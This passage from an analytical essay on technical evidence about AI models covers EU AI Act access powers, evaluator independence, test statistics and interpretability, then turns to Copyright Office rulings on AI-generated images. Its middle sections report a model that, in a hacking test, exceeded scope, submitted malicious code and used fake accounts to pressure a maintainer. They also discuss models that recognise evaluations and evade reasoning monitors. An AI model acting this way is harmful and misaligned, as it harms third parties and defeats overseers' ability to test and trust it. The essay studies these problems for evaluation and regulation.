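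Another clause lets the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the examiners do. A company that could read the examiners' prompts would learn what officials suspect, and it could fix those particular faults before anyone documented them. But companies also use logs to detect someone copying their model's weights, and switching the logs off removes that protection while outsiders have access. The regulation limits the power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Commission would be wise to keep its own full log, since it will later have to prove which version it tested, what settings it used and what results it got.

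Providers have a serious objection to giving regulators access to a model's weights, because every extra person with access is another way for them to leak. The weights may be a company's most valuable asset, and a thief could run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. RUSI (2026), a defence think tank in London, worked with 39 experts to map the risks of different kinds of access and ways to reduce them. The objection is strong against giving a regulator its own copy, but much weaker against letting examiners work on the company's hardware under the security that already applies to its staff. The regulation doesn't require a copy to leave the company's premises, so the Commission can usually get what it needs without one.

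A provider might also argue that Article 92 does not cover access to weights, since it mentions APIs, "further appropriate technical means and tools" and source code, while only the implementing regulation explicitly mentions weights. The Commission will presumably answer that access to weights is one of those further means, and the Court of Justice would have to decide.

### Who examines the model

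Courts need experts to interpret the material that this access produces. In English litigation each side usually hires its own experts, who owe a duty to the court but still depend on their client for fees and often for access. Each side can attack the other's report, so points on which the experts agree deserve considerable trust. A court-appointed expert doesn't depend on one side for fees, but a judge without technical training may struggle to spot that expert's mistakes. German judges may appoint an expert, but LG München I declined to do so in the song lyrics case. Appointing an expert also doesn't create access, so an expert who can use only the public interface will learn only what it shows.

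Regulators also have to decide who counts as independent. When the Commission appoints an expert under Article 92, the implementing regulation requires it to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a company in the field, and any contracts with the provider under investigation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and have proper security arrangements. The provider may object, but the Commission may end an appointment on that basis only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria.

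A recent contract is a factor to weigh but does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would be hard to apply. Christoph observes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and many gained their experience at the companies or under contract to them. The Commission can choose experts from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. The same problem arises on the panel, where one member, Marius Hobbhahn, founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

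The panel has some safeguards. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, with at most three from any country, and the European Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The Commission's list of members includes Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced Abate's appointment as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, with tasks that include model testing and evaluation. Abate is well qualified for either role, but a panel that can trigger an investigation by the AI Office should be separate from it, and holding both posts makes that separation less clear.

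The AI Office is also working on a system for scoring the outside evaluators that providers use. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office aims to score them on their qualifications and their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. In January 2027 the office will hold a workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks who should grade such evaluators, what they may publish, when a company may redact their reports, and whether they need cooling-off periods. An evaluator who spends a year among a company's engineers will understand the model far better than a visitor, but may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

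A regulator that uses outside experts still needs staff who can frame the questions and check the answers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office had more than 140 employees in June 2026. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That is a good-sized team for one investigation but a small one for handling replies from more than 30 companies. Christoph cites Pour Demain's recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

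For now, the office seems likely to scrutinize some companies less than others. Christoph notes that companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models can expect more trust, while others should expect more numerous and more detailed requests. This saves time, but signing the code is weak evidence that a company's answer to a particular request is true.

### Whistleblowers

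Insiders may know that a company's official answer is false. They can reveal that a training run was larger than the company reported, that a worrying test result never reached the regulator, or that engineers can still access a model after delivery. They are also the best way to uncover documents that nobody outside the company knew to request.

The AI Office has a Whistleblower Tool for people who work with AI providers, and a separate channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. It treats reports from both as confidential. A single report will seldom support a finding, since the informant may have seen only part of the project or may hold a grudge. It is most useful for making the next formal request more precise. A request for the results of the test on 3 March is much harder to evade than a request for all relevant evaluations. But a request that precise may also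 identify the source, so officials may have to ask for a wider set of documents than they want.

### The company's right to answer

Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can collect evidence and, in urgent cases, order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. An interim order requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before a full hearing. The order could therefore rest on a few documents and some quick tests.

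Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations, which may fill no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes of supporting evidence. Three weeks is short if the findings rest on months of testing, especially if the provider had its own logging turned off. A provider that wants to repeat the tests will need the Commission's prompts and settings, and it should ask for more time before the deadline passes, because the Commission need not consider anything that arrives late.

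The provider can see the file only after it receives the findings. It then gets every document the findings cite, with confidential passages removed. The rest of the file is normally open, without redactions, to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance. These advisers may not share what they read with the provider, and they must tell the Commission if they go to work for the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation. The Commission can withhold a document even from them in exceptional cases, and its internal papers and those of the Scientific Panel are not accessible.

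This arrangement protects the trade secrets of rivals and other witnesses, and it is better than refusing access. But the provider's engineers who could most easily find a mistake in a technical report may be unable to read all of it. The provider should therefore choose outside experts who already understand its kind of model, because those experts cannot show the engineers a confidential passage and ask what it means.

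If someone who supplies documents does not identify the business secrets in them and justify the claim when the Commission asks, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years, and the Commission can reopen a closed case if it based its decision on misleading information. Companies withdraw models much sooner than that, so an investigator who may need to test a model later should ask the company early to preserve its weights.

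### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK and US governments test frontier models without legal power to demand access. The UK does this through the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US uses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department.

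| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act | Agreements with companies | Agreements with companies |
| Access | Set by a Commission decision, up to employee level and beyond | Negotiated, often before release | Negotiated, often before release |
| Staff | More than 40 in the AI safety unit in June 2026 | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | A much smaller team in its early years |
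| If a company refuses | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Companies have reason to cooperate because they get free testing by specialists, some of whom understand weapons or cyberattacks better than the companies' own staff, and because they stay on good terms with a government that may buy their products or regulate them.

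But a company that gives access voluntarily can stop. The EU relied on voluntary access until August 2026. In May the Commission wanted access to new models with strong hacking abilities, and a spokesperson quoted by KFGO said that OpenAI had proactively offered it. The spokesperson described "good exchanges" with Anthropic but could not say whether access would follow. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic later offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two companies had comparable models but gave the same regulator different amounts of evidence, each for its own reasons.

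A voluntary arrangement with a well-staffed institute may well work better than legal power for discovering what a new model can do. The British institute built up its staff and methods while the AI Office was still waiting for its powers, and engineers may speak more freely to a visitor who cannot fine their employer. But a regulator that has to decide against a company's wishes needs the power to compel evidence, because a company has the most reason to refuse when the answer would hurt it.

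Whether an institute's results are useful in a legal determination depends on what the institute tested. UK AISI's guidance for outside evaluators starts with carefully defining an evaluation's objective, and a test designed for one objective may be useless for another. The institutes mainly study dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards. A report on how well a model finds flaws in software will not help a copyright judge decide whether the model's weights contain a song.

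## Weighing the technical evidence

A test that addresses the right legal question can still prove less than its result suggests. Suppose a company runs its model 300 times and never sees the behaviour that concerns a regulator. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials and on whether they could have revealed the behaviour at all.

### What a behavioural test proves

A behavioural test sends prompts to a model and records the output. One positive result can show that the model is capable of a behaviour, if the tester kept the full record and ruled out other explanations, such as a web search that supplied the text. It is weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs, so Getty's four watermarked pictures did not help its case about ordinary use. In a dispute over what a model's weights contain, a single sound result might have been enough.

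Negative results can limit how often a behaviour occurs, but they can't prove that it is absent. If the behaviour has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that *n* trials all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this 95% confidence limit the "rule of three". If the behaviour never appears in 300 trials, its rate is below about 1% at that confidence level, and 3,000 such trials lower the limit to about 0.1%.

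The 95% describes the test. If the model's true rate were 1% or higher, all 300 trials would be clean at most about one time in twenty. A rate below 1% can still matter, because a chatbot that misbehaves in 0.5% of a million similar conversations does so 5,000 times.

The same arithmetic shows that a test can easily miss a real behaviour. If a behaviour appears on average once in 176 tries, a tester who stops at 100 has a (175/176)¹⁰⁰, or about 57%, chance of never seeing it. The tester would need about 526 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This matters whenever one side relies on repeated prompts, as in GEMA v Suno, a case about a music generator.

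Counts above zero are uncertain too. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. The model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of the runs, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. If the true rate were 21%, the institute would have had roughly a 31% chance of seeing no such behaviour in five runs.

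All of these figures hold only if the trials are independent. At a temperature of zero, 300 runs of one prompt count as one trial, because the software picks the most likely token every time. With random sampling they count as 300 trials, but only of that prompt, and a slightly different wording might produce the behaviour on the first run. A test report should therefore give the number of different prompts as well as the number of runs.

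### Why a clean result can be wrong

Weak prompting is the most common source of error. If a tester gives up after a few obvious questions, the result reflects the tester's persistence as much as the model's ability. Tests of ability can also be too easy. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR concluded that the tasks could not put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely on other evidence. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder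 to measure.

The tested version may differ from the one people use. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, such as Fable 5. That was a sensible way to find out what the model itself would do, but the nine runs are much weaker evidence of what a Fable 5 customer would encounter. The version in use can also be less protected than the company describes, if a safeguard is not fully working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material.

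Companies also choose which results to report. If a model misbehaves in 5% of trials, a batch of 50 trials has only about an 8% chance of showing no misbehavior, but a company that runs 20 batches has about an 80% chance of getting at least one clean batch. Publishing only that batch would mislead readers even though its numbers were accurate. The remedy is to ask for every run, or to agree on the test before anyone sees the results.

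A summary can be wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research, and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. One answer can matter in a small survey, and METR also criticized the sample size and the wording of the questions.

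Sometimes the relevant cases never enter the sample. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the company believed its models might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic discovered that set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. A larger sample of the original transcripts would not have included the fourth incident, because it was not among them.

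Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse. This is much better evidence, and finding all four again is reassuring. But with only four known incidents, finding them all implies, at 95% confidence, only that the search catches more than about 47% of such incidents. Anthropic also already knew about these four when it designed the search.

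### Models that recognise a test

The errors described so far would affect tests of any machine. Tests of AI models are also subject to evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research warns about. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reported more signs that the model recognised evaluations. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This can make evaluation awareness harder to detect, because reading that reasoning is the usual way to find out whether a model has recognised a test.

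The UK AI Security Institute faced the same problem in its October 2026 investigation of the Mythos 5 incident. In the most serious run, the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario with other models and found that newer Claude models attacked less often and stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test. Either could lower the attack rate, so the lower rate alone cannot be used to determine the cause.

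Recognizing a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. A model that treats a scenario as a harmless exercise may attack targets that it would leave alone in real use, and a company with a bad result to explain has an incentive to suggest this. The institute checked by telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, although the model, when asked separately, often described such an attack as harmful. This result weakens that explanation but does not rule it out, because the model may have treated the statement about a real person as part of the exercise.

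If only a share *d* of *n* clean trials could have revealed the behaviour, the upper limit on its rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*). For example, if a model recognises nine tests out of ten and never shows the behaviour in those, *d* is 0.1, and 300 clean trials show only that the rate in ordinary use is below 10%, rather than below 1%. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no upper limit. Testers rarely know *d*, and counting the transcripts in which the model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for the share of tests it recognised.

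### What a model's internal activity can add

An examiner with access to the weights can look for recognition that never appears in the output. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and researchers in the field of *interpretability* try to work out what these represent. Their work has become more relevant to evidence because models now do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

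One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much a tiny change in each input number would change each output number. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed translation from activations to words for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate translation for each cluster and largely discards the clusters that translate badly. In their tests, it brought out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

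That improvement is a reason for courts to be cautious, because the concepts an expert reports from a model's layers depend partly on which version of the tool the expert used, and the tool may miss concepts that are present. Even a correct reading shows only that the information was present, not that it affected what the model did. A better experiment is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too, as researchers do when they suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested.

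According to Lindsey's statement of 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on safety research that could produce results within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that do this, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers described a similar turn away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

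No expert can currently fully explain to a judge why a large model produced a particular answer, and a judge should be suspicious of any expert who offers to. Internal evidence is best used as a check on behavioural evidence. If a model behaved well in a test and its activations show no sign that it recognised the test, the good behaviour deserves somewhat more trust. If the activations show strong signs that it did, the tester should redo the test.

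### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Many decision-makers will see only a company's report and perhaps an outsider's opinion of it, never the test data. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is a useful example because METR disclosed what it based its opinion on.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low". The previous report had rated it "very low". The new rating is based on a chain of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. One of the report's stated limitations is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

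For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

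METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

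METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. There are broadly three reasons to expect no catastrophe from a model: it could not cause one, safeguards would stop it, or it has no tendency to try. METR gave most weight to the first because it found the evidence for the other two inadequate. An argument from limited capabilities is sound while those limits hold, but each more capable model weakens it. METR (2025) had already relied partly on limited capabilities when it reviewed the risk from Claude Opus 4, and by June 2026 its own tasks could no longer set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. A regulator who applied the October review's conclusion to a later model could not count on the main argument for it.

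The review's criticisms deserve a lot of weight, because METR published them under an agreement that let Anthropic block them. METR also agreed that the risk was low, but that judgment deserves less weight, since the reviewers ran no new tests for it and called it a best guess.

Better access has since improved METR's evidence, though not necessarily the public's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, but it kept the right to redact confidential information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of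 this evidence had several plausible interpretations. With the wider access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check either judgment. METR does list the important evidence it could not discuss, and any expert who relies on confidential material should do the same.

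### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this uncertain, the result often depends on who has the burden of proof. In its review of the February report, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic would have failed if the law had required it to prove low risk from its own report, and a regulator required to prove high risk would have failed too.

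In ordinary litigation the party making a claim must prove it, and an English civil court asks whether the alleged fact is more likely than not to be true. Proving this is hard for a claimant when the other side holds the weights and logs. A legislature can move the burden with a presumption, as the AI Act does for models above its compute threshold. A court can also draw an inference against a company that fails to produce records it should have.

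There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the company that holds the evidence, but the rule has to require something that evidence can show. No number of trials can prove that a model *never* does something, so a workable rule sets a maximum rate and a test for it. For example, to show that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 uses, a company would need about 30,000 independent trials on realistic prompts in which the behaviour never occurs. If a behaviour is so harmful that even one occurrence is unacceptable, testing alone cannot meet the burden, and the company will have to rely on safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves.

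Someone reading a technical finding can work through these questions:

1. Does the law ask whether the model can do this at all, or how often it does it in ordinary use?
2. Which version did the tester examine, and with which filters, search tools and settings? If these differ from the product in dispute, who has shown that the difference doesn't matter?
3. How many independent trials were there, on how many different prompts? For a clean result, divide three by the number of trials and ask whether that rate would be acceptable.
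4. Did the tester try the method on a case with a known positive answer, and did it work?
5. Who chose the prompts and the results, and where are the runs that the report leaves out?
6. What did the tester do to find out whether the model recognised the test, beyond reading its output?
7. If the finding relies on internal activity, how often is the tool wrong, and did changing that activity change the behaviour?
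8. What did the company withhold, could it edit or veto the text, and would the conclusion survive without the confidential evidence?
9. Who bears the burden of proof, to what standard, and who loses if the answers to the other questions are "nobody knows"?

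## Deciding whether a user controls what a model produces

American copyright law protects only works with a human author. Anyone who types a description into an image generator and wants to copyright the resulting picture must therefore show that what it depicts came from them, not the software. The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyright claims, has spent four years working out how much of such a picture a user controls.

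### Zarya of the Dawn

The Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova, on 15 September 2022, the day it received the application. Kashtanova had written the story and generated the pictures with Midjourney, but the application did not mention AI. According to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?*, the Office learned about the use of AI from Kashtanova's social media posts and press reports. In October it warned that it would cancel the registration unless Kashtanova could show that a human had created the work. Kashtanova's lawyers answered that Midjourney was merely a tool, and that the selection and arrangement of words and pictures deserved protection in any case.

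In a letter of 21 February 2023, the Office ruled on who had authored the pictures. The leading precedent, an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph, describes an author as the "inventive or master mind" behind a picture. Nobody can measure that, so the Office used a technical proxy, which was whether a user could predict what Midjourney would produce. This is a sensible starting point, since a person who plans a picture and carries out the plan should know roughly how it will look.

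The evidence came from Kashtanova, who described entering "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts" to get the images they had in mind, and from Midjourney's website, where the user guide explained how the software handles prompts and seeds. Midjourney had an incentive to tell customers that prompts work well, so its warnings about the limits of prompts deserve some trust.

The Office found that a prompt influences the image but does not dictate it, and that the gap between what users ask for and what they get is too large for them to be the "master mind" behind the image. It replaced the registration with a narrower one covering the text and the selection and arrangement of text and images, but not the images themselves. Kashtanova had also altered the lips and mouth in one picture of the heroine, but the Office considered the change too slight to protect.

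The Office limited this finding to Kashtanova's use of Midjourney and added that other AI tools may operate differently. Manatt points out that a different version of Midjourney might give users more control.

### How noise becomes a picture

The letter relies on a particular account of how the software works. Like Stable Diffusion, Midjourney starts from a grid of random noise, which Midjourney's guide compares to television static. The model relates the prompt's tokens to patterns it learned in training.

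The method is easiest to follow in Stable Diffusion, whose design is public. At each step the network estimates which part of the grid is noise, and the software subtracts some of it. The network usually makes this estimate twice, once with the prompt (*eₚ*) and once without it (*e₀*), and the software exaggerates the difference:

*e* = *e₀* + *g* × (*eₚ* − *e₀*)

The user can set *g*, the guidance strength. A higher value pushes the picture harder towards what the network associates with the prompt, but those associations come from training, and the starting grid comes from a random number generator. The early steps settle most of the layout, so a different grid usually leads to a different composition even with the same prompt.

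The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a later lawsuit, describes several images that did not match their prompts. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four different rabbits. Several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. A longer prompt from the Zarya file asked for an elderly woman as a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship, but the woman in the picture was not elderly. Midjourney also warns in its guide that a user who asks for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake.

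The starting grid depends on the seed. If users don't choose a seed, the software picks one at random, so the same prompt normally gives a new picture each time. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) notes that repeating a prompt in Midjourney with the same seed, such as 123, gives nearly identical images. Small differences can remain, partly because computers don't always round the same calculation in the same way.

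### Two meanings of "unpredictable"

A picture can be unpredictable because it changes from one run to the next, or because the user cannot tell in advance what it will look like. Fixing the seed removes only the first kind of unpredictability. A user who sets the seed to 123 still has to run the software to find out what the picture will look like.

In its letter, the Office asked about the second kind, whether Kashtanova could predict the images ahead of time. An applicant who replies that the seed was fixed does not answer that question. But the Office has also failed to distinguish the two kinds. In its 2025 report, it treats the different outputs from identical prompts as further evidence that users lack control. If Midjourney used the same seed for everybody, each prompt would always give the same picture and that evidence would disappear, but users would have no more control than before.

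Repeatability still helps an examiner test what a prompt controlled. The examiner first keeps the prompt, changes the seed many times and lists the features that stay the same. In the Office's file, all twelve images from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" showed a green ceramic owl pitcher, but its shape, shade of green and eye colour varied. The examiner then fixes the seed and deletes words from the prompt one at a time to see which features disappear. A feature that stays the same across seeds but disappears when words are deleted probably came from the prompt. If it remains after the deletions, it more likely reflects a general tendency in the model's output, such as a certain kind of lighting.

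This test requires the prompt, the settings, the seed and the same version of the model, so artists who expect a dispute should keep all of them. The test also leaves a legal question open. It would show that the prompt caused the owl to appear, but an owl-shaped pitcher is only an idea, and copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself.

### Théâtre D'opéra Spatial

On 16 March 2023, the Office issued guidance for all works that contain AI-generated material. It told applicants to disclose any more than trivial amount of such material and to claim only what a human contributed. It compared prompts to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the software determines the rhymes, words and structure. The guidance calls for a case-by-case inquiry, but the comparison to a commissioned artist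 applies much of the reasoning about Midjourney to other systems.

Jason Allen's application was a harder case. In September 2022, Allen applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image made with Midjourney that had won an art prize at a state fair, and claimed sole authorship. The application did not mention AI, but the Copyright Office had seen the publicity and asked how the image was made. Allen reported entering prompts at least 624 times. Each attempt produced four images, and Allen used a "variations" feature to get four more that resembled a favourite. Allen then retouched the chosen image in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

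The Office offered to register Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. Allen refused and twice asked for reconsideration. The Office's Review Board issued the final refusal on 5 September 2023, reasoning that most of the image's expressive elements came from Midjourney's training data and the initial noise.

Allen also declined to reveal the prompts, saying that this would be like explaining a magic trick. He described them only generally, as covering the subject, tone, colours, composition and style. The Office therefore could not compare the final prompt with the picture, which would have been the best available evidence of control. In most model-specific determinations the company holds the important evidence, but here the applicant held it, and it was reasonable to count his withholding it against him.

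The Office again relied on Midjourney's guide, which advises customers to use short, simple sentences and warns that the software will randomise anything they leave out. Because this advice is for beginners, it is weaker evidence of what an expert could achieve in 624 attempts. Allen made the image in 2022 and the Board decided a year later, so a careful board would also record which version of Midjourney the guide described.

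### Chance, effort and choice

Kashtanova's lawyer objected to the proxy itself in IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023). He argued that the legal standard is a "modicum of creativity" and that the Office should have looked at the human's input instead of the tool's output. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports a similar argument from Allen, that nobody could call a prize-winning picture "garden variety". The Office replies that a work must be creative and the applicant must have created it, and that its refusal concerned only the second requirement. This is legally correct, but it leaves open whether prediction is a good way to identify the creator.

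Photography offers the best argument that a person can control a work without being able to predict the result. Copyright law protects the pictures of a wildlife photographer who leaves a camera in the forest without knowing which animal will walk past, and the paintings of Jackson Pollock, who could not foresee where every drop of paint would land. The US Copyright Office responded in its 2025 report that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and that the photographer chooses the angle, location and exposure. It concluded that what matters is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome".

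That is a better proxy than the one in the Zarya letter, and in effect corrects it. Foreseeing a result and controlling it often go together, but a person can foresee a result without controlling it, just as a customer who orders the same dish every week can predict the dish without having cooked it.

The comparison with photography still causes the Office some difficulty. A photograph's copyright covers only what the photographer contributed. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, which both sides cite, a court held that the copyright in a picture of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. Photographers therefore get protection without controlling everything in the frame. By the same logic, a long prompt that fixes some details of an image could earn protection for those details. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman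 and Matthew Sag similarly told the Office that sophisticated prompts that specify details should be enough. The Office answers that prompts convey ideas and the software determines how those ideas are expressed. That is convincing for "soft lighting", which describes thousands of possible pictures, but less so as prompts become more specific and models follow them more closely.

The other main objection concerns effort. One group of publishers compared a user who keeps revising a prompt to a painter who reworks a canvas until it looks right, while the Authors Guild compared the same user to someone spinning a roulette wheel. American copyright law does not protect a work for the effort alone, since the Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory in 1991, so the 624 attempts matter only if they are evidence of control. The Office treats them as evidence against control, because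 a person in control would not need so many. But an artist with a very exact picture in mind could also need many attempts.

A better reason to give little weight to the number of prompts is that they don't accumulate the way a painter's brushstrokes do on a canvas. The Copyright Office says it has no evidence in its file that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one, and that Allen could only accept or reject a whole image each time. This is slightly overstated, because the variations feature did carry over the style and composition of an earlier image, and Allen presumably learned from his failures. Even so, he could not keep one figure and replace another.

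Allen could still claim that he became the picture's author by choosing it. Lawyers call this "authorship by adoption", and it comes from a 1951 case in which a judge remarked that an engraver startled by thunder may adopt the resulting slip as part of the work. The Office replies that the engraver at least made the slip. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, told the Office that a person who looks in a gallery for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one has not painted it.

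Choosing among the generated images also seems to give the user little control. At four images per prompt, 624 prompts produce 2,496 candidates, and picking one is equivalent to making about 11 yes-or-no decisions (log₂ 2,496 ≈ 11.3). The wording of the prompts adds to the user's contribution, but a crowded opera scene contains far more than 11 visual choices.

### Editing parts of an image

The Office received more than 10,000 comments before it published the 2025 report, and about half addressed whether AI output can be copyrighted. The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control, "based on the functioning of current generally available technology". Better tools might change this conclusion. The Office noted that they could also strengthen it, because some systems now put another layer of software between the user and the picture by rewriting the user's prompt before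 generating anything.

The Office tested this with a prompt to Google's Gemini that described a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and included a long list of photographic terms. The image had the cat, the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt, and a human hand was holding the newspaper. A second run produced a very different image. Two runs of one prompt are enough to show that a model can fail to follow instructions, but they provide little evidence of how much control a skilled user could achieve with many prompts.

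The Office is more likely to register a work when the user does more than write prompts. In 2023 it registered *Rose Enigma*, for which Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic image. The outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems remain visible in the result. The registration covers those elements but not the realistic skin or the lighting. For *Suryast*, software applied the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph. The Office refused to register that picture because the photograph was no longer clearly visible in the result.

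Editing can also give a user control over the output. Midjourney's "Vary Region" tool lets a user mark part of an image and regenerate only that part with a new prompt. In Midjourney's demonstration, a user turns a trail through a meadow into a stream and leaves the rest alone. The Office accepts that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements, and it decides case by case whether the changes are creative enough. The software still fills the marked area from noise, so the user cannot foresee exactly what the stream will look like, but the user does decide where it goes and what stays around it.

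By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works that include AI-generated material, and a year later its lawyers put the number in the thousands. These registrations cover only the human contribution.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

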